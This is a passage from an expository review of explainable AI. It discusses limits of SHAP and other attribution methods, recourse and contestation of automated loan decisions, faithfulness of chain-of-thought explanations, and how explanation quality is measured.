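The comparison is a fair warning, and it applies to counterfactuals too, since p-values are misused despite having a clear interpretation. But p-values come with a guarantee. If the test's assumptions hold, a scientist who rejects the null hypothesis only when the p-value is below 0.05 will reject a true one at most 5 percent of the time. Statisticians also rely on p-values because they can't observe the whole population, whereas a lender can run its model on any application.

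In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) investigate whether attributions could have a similar guarantee. They consider a user who sees only the attribution and must decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the output and the average output. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution must depend only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

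For any such method, and any rule for reading its results, they proved that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the worst-case probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Flipping a coin without using the model achieves 0.5 on both, so no way of reading the attribution guarantees better results than guessing.

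Suppose, for example, that a second lender's model gives 0.10 for neither feature, 0.50 for high debt alone, 0.40 for a late payment alone and 0.60 for both. Compared with a person with neither feature, an applicant with both has attributions of 0.30 for debt and 0.20 for the late payment. The score and the attributions are the same as the first lender's, but removing one feature no longer gets the applicant a loan, because 0.50 and 0.40 are both above the cutoff of 0.35. The theorem's proof constructs pairs of models like these for any two behaviors that a user might want to tell apart.

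The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to contain such pairs, a condition neural networks easily meet. It also assumes features that can take many values and a comparison population that includes people unlike the one in question. It does not apply to linear models, where attributions do reveal the model's behavior. Because a worst case may be rare among models that people train, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments.

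The experiments used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets, with ten neural networks trained on each. For 20 test cases per dataset, they tested whether the attributions predicted how the output would change when features were moved up or down by as much as a tenth of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and methods based on the slope of the output near the case did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

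These results are strong evidence against using SHAP to decide which way to change a feature. They don't show that SHAP miscalculates anything, because SHAP compares a case with a population, whereas the experiments tested small changes to one case. People do confuse the two, however. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival.

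They propose testing the model directly. To find out whether any of ten features affects the output, a user can vary those features many times and observe the result. For models whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90 percent of those that respond to the features, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but two are enough for the refused applicant.

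### Credit for features unrelated to the outcome

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes another way a faithful explanation of a model can mislead people about the world. In its example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses a patient's age to work out whether their blood pressure is unusually high. Age improves the prediction even though it doesn't predict the disease by itself. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

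The simplest case has two features. One, *X*₂, is noise unrelated to the outcome *Y*, and the other is *X*₁ = *Y* − *X*₂. The best model adds the two features, which cancels the noise and recovers *Y* exactly. Both features have a weight of 1, although *X*₂ contains no information about *Y*. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) works out how common explanation methods behave on such two-feature models. Haufe and colleagues list SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals among the methods that give importance to suppressors such as *X*₂.

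As with the asthma rule, whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know which inputs the model needs gets the right answer, because predictions would be worse without age. A doctor who rejects the model because age has nothing to do with the disease would be making a mistake, and so would a scientist who announced a link between age and the disease. Haufe and colleagues add that readable models have the same problem, since people can see the weight of 1 on *X*₂ and still misunderstand it. Restricting a model's form therefore doesn't remove the need to know how its features are related.

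Related features also make rankings unstable, because equally accurate models can rely on different ones, as Efron's forests did. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. A ranking that follows each model closely may change whenever the lender retrains. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that a single group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attribution fail, even for very simple functions, and proposes scoring groups of features. In the loan table, the combination would get its own score of 0.20, like the pair term in an additive model.

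### Explanations that mislead on purpose

A lender that didn't want to discuss debt could choose the population in which debt gets 0.03, and every number it published would be correct. Haufe and colleagues note that a provider can also exploit disagreement between methods by reporting whichever result suits it. Researchers have also shown that providers can manipulate models or explanation methods so that the explanations look harmless while the decisions stay much the same.

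An applicant who receives one explanation is unlikely to notice. An auditor can do more by fixing the method and the comparison population in advance, and by running the model on cases the auditor chooses. Bordt and colleagues also recommend measuring fairness directly instead of inferring it from explanations.

### Narrower questions and stated limits

Even an honest lender's explanations can be uninformative if its model is complicated. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the decision alone would have allowed. They prove that SHAP values are uninformative when the model could be a decision tree of any depth. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for people who share at least one exact feature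 value with her. A deep enough tree can change its predictions for any finite list of people who share none, without changing her SHAP values. The same values become informative if the user knows that the tree's depth is limited.

This result also complicates the claim that counterfactuals pass, because a counterfactual can have a clear interpretation and still reveal almost nothing about the rest of the model. If a counterfactual is certain to be the closest one, the applicant learns that every smaller change would leave the decision the same. Practical search programs do not guarantee that they find the closest one, so she learns only that one altered application would succeed. A complicated model might refuse an application that differs from it very slightly.

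This standard is strict because it counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. A bank is unlikely to use a model that behaves so erratically, but the applicant has no way to know that. Günther and colleagues propose requiring the provider to tell her through an explanation card, which contains the explanation, the range of cases in which it holds, and a warning about conclusions that do not follow.

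Günther and colleagues give an example from a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. The advice remains valid if she saves more, as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Changes to her housing or other loans make no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependents might. Similar applicants under 26.5 get the same decision and the same advice. The researchers prove that a counterfactual with a region of stability like this one is informative, even when the model as a whole is complicated.

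A second card helps a doctor to read SHAP values. In one example, the model's predicted risk of heart disease for a patient fell as age increased. The SHAP values for age suggested the opposite, since they rose with age among similar patients, but the contributions of other features changed too. The card plots the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients alongside the largest and smallest changes in prediction that result from altering age alone. When the gap between these limits is wide, the doctor can see that the SHAP values are a poor guide to the effect of age.

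This is a good reply to much of the criticism above, because it replaces a vague claim about importance with specific claims that an auditor could check by running the model. It works best where the model is simple, at least locally. For the four-line loan table, a complete card would be the table itself. For a complicated model, the region of stability may be so small that the card mainly shows that the explanation is worthless. The card also depends on the provider's honesty and is no longer valid if the lender retrains its model.

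### A language model's written reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning before answering, which is called chain of thought. Moshkovitz and colleagues list it among post hoc explanations, together with attributions and counterfactuals. It is certainly an explanation, but it is less clearly post hoc, because the model itself writes the reasoning and then uses it as input when producing the answer.

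A language model's written reasoning can affect its answer, but it is not a full record of how the model reached its decision. A large neural network produces each word, and its calculations do not appear in the text. Suppose a lender asks a language model to assess the applicant. The model writes that her high debt together with a late payment makes default likely, and recommends refusal. The recommendation might also depend on her name, which the reasoning never mentions.

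The lender can test this by changing the name and running the model again, several times if its answers vary. If the recommendation changes with the name but the reasoning still mentions only debt and late payments, the explanation is incomplete. The lender can also alter a step in the reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the recommendation stays the same whatever the step contains, that step probably had little effect on it.

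Bordt and colleagues consider algorithmic explanations only superficially similar to the reasons people give for their own behavior. A model's written reasoning resembles human reasons more closely than a list of SHAP values does, which makes it easier to believe but no more likely to be faithful. By their standard, it lacks an interpretation until someone establishes how the text relates to the decision. A lender that passes such reasoning on to a refused applicant is giving her an explanation, but should first check it against the model's behavior.

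## Recourse and contestation for people affected by a decision

A refused loan applicant can use an explanation to seek recourse or to contest the decision. In seeking recourse, she accepts that the lender judged her correctly and asks what to change before she applies again. In contesting the decision, she argues that the lender misjudged her and asks it to reverse the refusal. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat these as opposite starting points. An applicant who seeks recourse wants to change both the decision and whether she would repay, so that she gets a loan and repays it. An applicant who contests a refusal believes she would have repaid the loan, so only the decision has to change.

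*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as cooperative and contestation as adversarial. A lender may lose trust or become liable for the harm if it helps an applicant find the lender's mistake.

Counterfactual explanations seem to suit both recourse and contestation. They take little computation and are easy for a layperson to follow. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed searching for them in 2017, argued that they help people contest decisions by showing which facts made the difference, and that a lender can produce them without explaining its model's internal workings. But Freiesleben and colleagues object that the 2017 proposal never specified when a challenge based on a counterfactual should succeed.

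Removing either the late payment or the high debt would reverse the decision to refuse the applicant. She can pay off the debt but can't undo a late payment, so only the debt is useful for recourse. If she actually paid on time, the record of a late payment gives her grounds to contest the decision. Huang and Grote think a single counterfactual will rarely serve both recourse and contestation, because the features a decision-maker has no right to use, such as race or age, are mostly ones people can't change.

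### Conditions for usable recourse

Advice is useless if it concerns something the person can't change. Huang and Grote give the example of telling a rejected job applicant that she would have got an interview if she had been three years younger.

The change must also be realistic for the person, and a search program's measure of distance may be a poor guide to how hard a change is. In the loan table, clearing the high debt is a single switch from yes to no, whether the applicant owes a little over the limit or ten times as much. People also differ in what they find easy, which is another reason to offer several counterfactuals.

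Features affect one another, too. If the lender's model also counted savings, an applicant who used her savings to pay off her debt would improve one feature and worsen another. Huang and Grote report that Karimi and colleagues propose searching for the easiest action instead of the nearest altered record, using a causal model to predict what else each action would change. This is a better target, but the lender then needs to know what causes what, which it can't learn from its loan records.

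Freiesleben and colleagues' definition adds that recourse should change the real outcome. Suppose the applicant follows advice to move her debt to a relative, where the lender can't see it. Her predicted risk falls to 0.20 and she gets the loan, but she still owes as much as before. If she then defaults, the advice has harmed both her and the lender. Lipton's borrowers, who improved their scores by requesting higher credit limits, also changed the prediction without becoming more likely to repay.

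Finally, the advice is reliable only if the lender keeps the same model and threshold until she reapplies. Suppose the lender ignores late payments after two years, and she waits. Her risk will then be 0.30, so the lender will refuse her again if it has since lowered its threshold below that. Clearing the debt would have been safer advice, since a risk of 0.20 leaves a wider margin. A model can also change because people follow the advice. If many borrowers hide their debts, low recorded debt will become a weaker sign of repayment, and the retrained model will give it less weight. A lender could promise to honor its advice for a fixed period, but it would then have to make some loans it expected to lose money on.

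Even recourse that meets all these conditions puts the burden of change on the applicant. If a clerk recorded the late payment by mistake, advice to clear her debt would leave her to make up for the lender's error.

### When a decision is wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions about the same person *i*. In their notation, *y* is 1 if she would repay and 0 if not, and a decision of 1 grants the loan:

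- The normatively correct decision is *d*\*(*i*) = *y*. A lender that knew the future would lend to exactly those people who were going to repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is *d*(*x*) = 1 if *p*(*x*) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here *p*(*x*) is the true probability of repayment for people with her true features *x*, and τ is the threshold the lender has chosen.
- The actual decision is *d̂*(*x̃*) = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ, and 0 otherwise. The lender has only the model's estimate *p̂* and the recorded features *x̃*, and both may contain errors.

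Refusing anyone whose risk of default is above 0.35 is the same as setting τ at 0.65. The refused applicant's estimated probability of repayment is 0.40, so the actual decision is 0.

A decision is "normatively correct" if it fits the lender's own principle of lending to people who will repay, whether or not it is morally right. These definitions don't cover an applicant's complaint that the threshold is too strict. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this approach because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender is more likely to give way to an argument based on its own rules.

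From these definitions they derive four levels of error, with the strongest grounds for a challenge at the top. The loan examples are invented:

| Level | What is wrong | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision doesn't match the real outcome | The refused applicant would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision isn't the one that her true features warrant | The late payment never happened, and 70 percent of people with her true record repay |
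| Somewhere contestability | Someone with a similar record gets an epistemically incorrect decision | The lender wrongly grants a loan to someone with slightly more debt |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimated probability is wrong for someone with a similar record | The model puts that person's risk at 0.50 when it is 0.45, and the refusal stands either way |

If the recorded features are right, an epistemically incorrect decision implies an error at both lower levels, but errors at those levels don't imply an epistemically incorrect decision. Normative and epistemic errors can also occur separately. If 100 applicants each have a true default risk of 0.60, the lender is epistemically correct to refuse them all, yet about 40 would have repaid. Refusing those 40 was normatively wrong, but none of them can prove it at the time.

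### What a strange explanation can reveal

People often notice a problem when an explanation conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a deep decision tree on German credit records and found a refused applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks. In the nearest counterfactual, the applicant would have been approved by asking for 38 marks more. Most people expect similar applicants to get the same decision, and they don't expect asking for more money to improve anyone's chances. LIME gave a similarly odd result, a positive weight on the amount requested.

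If common sense is right here, the applicant can conclude that at least one of the two decisions is wrong, but the wrong one might be the approval at 1,382 marks. The tree made mistakes in many places. It got only 68 percent of test cases right, while approving everyone would have got about 70 percent right.

A small constructed case shows this for counterfactuals. Applicants have one feature *x* between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repayment. The lender approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5. The model's estimate is 2*x* up to the midpoint, which rises too fast, and 2 − 2*x* after it, so the lender approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses an applicant at 0.20 and would approve her at 0.26. Similar people should get the same decision here, but that decision should be refusal, so the approval at 0.26 is the mistake and her refusal should stand.

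LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. For an applicant at 0.60, LIME shows that a higher *x* lowers the model's estimate, although a higher *x* always makes repayment more likely. LIME describes the model correctly here, and the applicant's intuition is also right. The model's probabilities are wrong (it gives her 0.80 instead of 0.60), but every decision within 0.1 of her is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues require two conditions to draw even this conclusion from LIME in general: the features must vary independently in the altered copies, and the surrogate must fit closely, with an average squared error smaller than the variance of the feature's own term.

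An anchor for the same lender might be "applicants with a long loan and little in their checking account are nearly always refused". Someone might hold that good savings are a sufficient reason to lend. If that is right, the theorem implies that the lender is wrongly refusing some people who fit the anchor and have good savings, provided their share of the people near the applicant exceeds the anchor's error rate.

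The argument is less convincing for anchors than for counterfactuals. If the rule about savings is correct and the applicant has those savings, the decision to refuse her is wrong, and she can show this without an anchor. Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample avoids this problem by using a person at 0.55 and a rule that covers only people below 0.5. In practice, the hard part is proving that the rule is correct. For example, a high salary can seem a sufficient reason to lend until one considers that the applicant may also have a large debt.

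Common sense can also be wrong, in which case its conflict with the explanation reveals nothing about the decision. For example, a lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and very high incomes may come from unstable work.

### Evidence for reversing a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues find three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. The simplest is evidence that a feature value is wrong. If the late payment was a recording error, the applicant's true record shows high debt but no late payment. Her predicted probability of default falls from 0.60 to 0.30, below the threshold of 0.35, so the lender should grant the loan. If the threshold were 0.25, the correction would change her score but not the decision.

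The theorem behind this assumes that she can prove her true features and that the model decides correctly. A lender can hardly deny the second assumption while relying on the model for everyone else. The proof requires only that the model be right about people with high debt and no late payment, so she doesn't have to defend the model in general.

To use this argument, she needs to see the record the lender used. Freiesleben and colleagues also propose what-if access, which would let her run the model on a limited number of inputs she chooses. She could then learn whether correcting the record would change the decision before spending time proving the error.

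Overruling evidence is a fact that the model doesn't use but that would change the decision if it were included. A student accused of cheating might produce her drafts and handwritten notes. The refused applicant might show that she missed the payment because she was in hospital. Suppose people with high debt and this kind of late payment default 32 percent of the time. Refusing her was epistemically correct given the recorded features, but it is incorrect once the lender knows about the hospital stay.

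Freiesleben and colleagues support such appeals with a theorem that using the extra features never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions, provided the model gives the true probabilities both with and without them. As stated, this holds only when the threshold is one half. Suppose the lender, with its threshold of 0.35, makes loans to a group whose risk is 0.30, and new evidence then divides the group into halves with risks of 0.20 and 0.40. The lender now refuses the riskier half, although 60 percent of them would have repaid, and its share of wrong decisions rises from 30 to 40 percent. The lender is still better off, because it chose its threshold on the basis that a default costs more than a lost customer. The argument for considering new evidence still holds if each error is weighted by its cost.

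The lender has no records of hospital stays, so nobody can calculate the 32 percent. The applicant has to persuade a person that her reason matters, and she will naturally leave out facts that count against her. Some refusals are also wrong even though no evidence could show it at the time. Freiesleben and colleagues mention an applicant with a hopeless record who will later win the lottery and repay.

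Predictive multiplicity means that equally good models make conflicting predictions about the same person. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random seed, and different choices give different members of the Rashomon set. Suppose the lender repeats its procedure 100 times, and 70 of the models refuse an applicant while 30 approve. If she should get the loan, 70 models are wrong, and if she shouldn't, 30 are wrong. A model picked at random from the 100 is therefore wrong about her with a probability of at least 30 percent. In general,

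P(wrong decision) ≥ min{P(approve), P(refuse)}

where the probabilities refer to the random choice of model. This assumes that her recorded features are correct and that the lender drew its model at random from the same process, with no good reason to think it better than the others.

This evidence is a better reason to review a refusal than to reverse it. The bound can never exceed 50 percent, so it can't show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It is also zero when all the models agree, even if they are all wrong. A lender that reversed every refusal on which some models disagreed would in effect be loosening its threshold. Multiplicity would not help the applicant in the loan example, because the linear model's estimate of 0.40 is also above the lender's threshold.

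Freiesleben and colleagues accept that providing these kinds of evidence costs money. A lender would have to train extra models and read what applicants send in, and what-if access might expose trade secrets. They reply that if an organization can't give people a real way to challenge a decision, perhaps it shouldn't automate that decision. This argument is most persuasive when the challenge is about wrong feature values, since showing people their own records costs little.

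### Where counterfactuals still help

Huang and Grote set a lower bar for contestation. They ask only whether counterfactuals can provide evidence strong enough to trigger a review, which they distinguish from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. By that standard, the applicant who was refused for asking for 38 marks too little has a good case for having a bank employee look at her file. The theorems about errors "somewhere" are compatible with this, since they concern whether her refusal is wrong rather than whether it should be reviewed.

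A counterfactual can be most useful for contesting discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough for a challenge without further evidence, because the objection to using race does not depend on whether the prediction was accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately exclude such ethical grounds, so their negative results do not cover this case.

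A counterfactual is often only the first step in contesting a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose poor results on personality tests led to rejections and a discrimination lawsuit. A counterfactual could establish that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would also have to show that his disorder caused the result and had little bearing on the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support this, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not.

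The employer may also never provide the counterfactual that would reveal discrimination. Changing only an applicant's race or only her sex might make no difference, while changing both gets her the interview. Even if each feature has only one alternative value, there are 7 combinations to check for three features and 31 for five. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the damaging ones, as the bank did with gender in the example by Martens and colleagues.

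Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find other errors. In one of Huang and Grote's hypothetical cases, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its file overstates her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if it happened to include that ratio and a limit she already met. The bank could find the mistake more reliably by asking her to check the file.

In another case, a model predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan, and vegans often get too little iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" reveals which pattern the model relied on, though he needs medical knowledge to see that it doesn't apply to him. He can then contest the prediction with his diagnosis, which is overruling evidence in Freiesleben and colleagues' terms.

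Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people ask their own questions. Instead of receiving one counterfactual, a person could test changes to several factors that she suspects made the difference. She knows her own circumstances, and the decision-maker would have less control over what she learns. This is close to what-if access and has the same drawback, because enough queries would let someone copy the model or infer private information from it. Four queries would reproduce the whole loan table. Organizations would therefore have to limit the number of queries, and people might use theirs on the wrong features.

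Huang and Grote therefore also want case workers with legal and statistical knowledge to help people choose. They admit that this raises the cost, so counterfactuals lose much of their appeal as a cheap solution. Both papers argue mainly from definitions and constructed cases, so it remains unknown how many wrong decisions such help would uncover.

### Explanations that discourage appeals

All of this matters only if people challenge decisions, and an explanation may make them less willing to. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, reports an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. The researchers told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave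 a third no explanation.

With an explanation, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

Fewer appeals are a benefit when the rulings are correct, but an appeal may be the only way to correct a wrong one. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavorable rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and people appeal 40 percent of both the correct and the wrong rulings. If explanations reduce the rate to 30 percent for both, the court hears 90 fewer appeals against correct rulings, but 10 more wrong rulings go unchallenged. An explanation that helped people recognize errors would reduce appeals against correct rulings and increase appeals against wrong ones.

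The experiment gives little reason to think its explanations worked that way. The reported results don't separate correct rulings from wrong ones. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust, and a court can make people feel just as respected when its ruling is wrong.

Research on human judges and earlier work on AI judges suggest that the effect on perceived fairness is real. In *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background*, a study of 189 defendants in Dutch criminal cases, those who felt more fairly treated were less inclined to protest against the outcome. This is a correlation, and a lenient sentence might also make a hearing feel fairer. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people saw a smaller gap in fairness between human and AI judges when the AI's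 rulings were more interpretable or when it held a hearing.

Findings from imagined appeals may also not hold for real ones, which take time and money. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the UK justice system, found no study of how AI assistance affected the people in whose cases it was used.

A court could tell people how to challenge its ruling, which might keep the gain in trust without discouraging justified appeals. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests notices that specify what evidence a person would need to win an appeal, and argues that AI would make it much cheaper to write one for each case. The refused applicant's notice would list the late payment and its date, and state that proof of payment on time would reverse the refusal.

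## Measuring interpretability and explanation quality

Trust is a poor measure of an explanation's quality, because the explanations in the Dublin court experiment could have raised trust in wrong rulings as easily as in correct ones. Researchers have proposed many other measures, most of which don't involve people.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do all or part of the real task with the explanation, and researchers check whether they catch more errors, discover new facts or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the result with how much explanations written by people help others do the same task. Application-grounded evaluation gives the most direct evidence available, but it is expensive, and a result about doctors reading X-rays may not hold for loan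 officers.

In a human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task. Researchers can recruit more participants and control the difficulty, for example to find out which explanations people understand best when they have little time. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. Someone who sees the loan scorecard and an applicant with high debt and a late payment should answer "refuse", even if that applicant would have repaid. In counterfactual simulation, participants also see the output and work out what would change it. A simpler design asks people which of two explanations is better, but they may prefer a false explanation.

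A functionally-grounded evaluation measures a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of rules in a model, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this makes most sense once experiments with people have validated the proxy, though it may also suit methods that are still immature or cases where experiments would be unethical. If a developer cuts a decision tree from nine leaves to seven, the tree is smaller, but only an experiment can show whether loan officers make fewer mistakes with it.

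To connect the levels, Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and each method's performance on each task as the entries. Patterns in the table could reveal which tasks need similar explanations, so that a result for one could guide work on another. The table would be difficult to fill because every entry requires its own experiment.

### Common proxies

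Researchers often measure stability and completeness, besides sparsity, simulatability and faithfulness to the model. An explanation is stable if it changes little between nearly identical cases, and complete if it covers enough of the model's behavior for its purpose. Forward simulation measures simulatability directly, while an automated proxy might count the steps in the calculation.

A bad explanation can score well on several of these measures. If a lender sends every refused applicant the same sentence about debt, its explanations are sparse and perfectly stable. Stability can also conflict with faithfulness. The German credit tree refused a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved one of 1,382, and a faithful explanation has to change as abruptly as the decision does.

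Completeness also has a narrower, arithmetical sense. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, favor a method that divides a network's output among the pixels of an image so that the shares add up to the output. SHAP values add up in a similar way, but an applicant still can't learn from them what to change. Moshkovitz and colleagues use the broader sense. Their example is a saliency map that correctly highlights a breast lesion the radiologist has already found, but doesn't help with the diagnosis or with deciding what to do next.

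### Three tests of faithfulness

Researchers developed the best-known tests of faithfulness for saliency maps of images.

One way to test a saliency map is to randomize the model and see whether the map changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. A map that stays the same cannot reflect what the network learned. In another version, they trained the network on shuffled labels. The plain gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a slight change in each pixel, passed both versions. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, failed. Its maps looked much like those of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using the network.

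A map that passes this test depends on the model but could still describe it wrongly. Failing may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the data. Guided backpropagation passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label.

Another test is to delete features. Samek and colleagues rank the regions of an image by their supposed importance, remove them with the most important first, and record how quickly the network's score falls. A faster fall suggests a better ranking. However, an image with regions removed looks unlike the training data, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in a large image collection, and a network's accuracy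 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent, so most of the fall had come from the unfamiliar images rather than from lost information.

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with an average color, then trains new networks from scratch. If the ranking is good, the new networks should do worse than networks trained after random deletion. The results for two methods show how far the tests can diverge:

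| Method | Randomizing the model | Deleting without retraining | Deleting and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passes | Appears to work | Worse than random deletion |
| Guided backpropagation | Fails | Appears to work | Worse than random deletion |

The tests can give different results because they measure different things. Randomizing checks whether an explanation depends on the model, deleting checks whether this model's output changes when a feature is removed, and retraining checks whether any model could predict as accurately without that feature. Suppose the lender's records also include the fee it charges after every late payment. Its model uses the late payment and ignores the fee, and an explanation correctly credits only the late payment. The explanation passes the randomization test if scrambling the model changes it. It passes the deletion test because removing the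 late payment lowers the applicant's score from 0.60 to 0.30. But it fails the retraining test because a new model can use the fee instead and be just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and delete features in several stages, so that accuracy should drop once every copy of the information is gone.

An explanation can also do well on the retraining test (ROAR) without containing any information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each image in a collection of bird photographs. When they chose the pixels at random, retrained networks still got 71 percent right. When they deleted one random rectangle of the same size, accuracy fell to 28 percent. By the test's standard the rectangle is a far better explanation, although neither choice used any information about the model. Blurring a saliency map cannot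 add information about the network either, but it improved the map's ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The methods that did best for Hooker and colleagues tended to remove whole objects, so part of their success may come from the shape of what they delete.

### Why faithfulness scores disagree

Tabular data avoids some of these problems, but its faithfulness scores can still conflict. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a score from −1 to 1 that changes features and checks whether the prediction moves in line with the attributions. A simple version, the correlation between each feature's attribution and the fall in output when that feature is removed, is easy to calculate for the refused loan applicant:

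| | High debt | Late payment |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value, compared with a person with neither | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| SHAP value, compared with the population | 0.031 | 0.261 |
| Fall in output if "removed" means set to "no" | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Fall in output if "removed" means varied as in the population | 0.040 | 0.270 |

With only two features, the correlation must be 1 or −1. If removing a feature means setting it to "no", the SHAP values in the top row score 1 and those in the next row score −1. If removing a feature means letting it vary as it does in the population, the scores swap. Both sets of SHAP values are correct, so the score mainly measures whether the test and the explanation use the same comparison.

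*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces conflicts between faithfulness tests to three choices: which altered cases a test compares with the original, how it assesses each comparison, and how it combines the results. These conflicts are common in practice. *DocXEval* (2026), which tested explanations of models that read documents, found that one faithfulness measure correlated with others at about 0.5 to 0.65, while two measures did not correlate with the rest. If a regulator required "faithful" explanations without specifying a test, each lender could choose a test that its own explanations passed.

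### What researchers and practitioners check

Moshkovitz and colleagues analyzed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences, which they date to 2023 and 2024. They selected the papers by keyword and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes/no questions about what each paper claimed to do. By this count, 77 percent proposed new methods, 56 percent tested faithfulness, 11 percent included a user study, and 11 percent formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve.

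These figures are approximate. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 percent of them, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be from 70 to 96 percent. An error rate of 12 percent could also change a result of 11 percent considerably. The detailed results also include a 2025 conference, although the share of papers with user studies was between 8 and 12 percent at every conference. The survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

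Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched more widely and found even fewer studies with people. Of 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability, 128 (0.7 percent) reported a human study. The search relied on terms that suggested human involvement, so it may have missed studies that used other words. By either count, most claims that a method helps people understand a model are made without testing the method on people.

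Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked the 34 researchers and practitioners in their survey what the explanations were for. Respondents could choose several goals, and 59 percent wanted to understand patterns in data, 59 percent to increase trust, and 53 percent to debug or improve a model. Only 9 percent mentioned complying with regulations. About 71 percent of respondents worked in universities, so lenders and hospitals may well have different priorities.

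Fifteen of the 34 respondents (44.1 percent) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The same number had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which is a risky way to test faithfulness. A doctor who checked the pneumonia model this way would have rejected the accurate explanation that asthma lowered its predicted risk. Only 35 percent used a quantitative measure, and 12 percent used a user study. Another 15 percent did not check because the explanations matched what they expected.

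### A checklist and three objections

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to settle what explanations are for before inventing more methods. They offer a checklist for new papers:

1. Definition: the paper states a precise objective, including who the explanation is for.
2. Falsifiable claims: some experiment could prove the main claim wrong.
3. Faithfulness: the paper tests this in a way that fits its objective, and does not rely on a convincing picture.
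4. Application: the paper describes a concrete use, which "helps trust" is not.
5. Evaluation in context: people use the explanation in its intended setting. Where that is impossible, researchers can use an automated measure that they have validated for the task.

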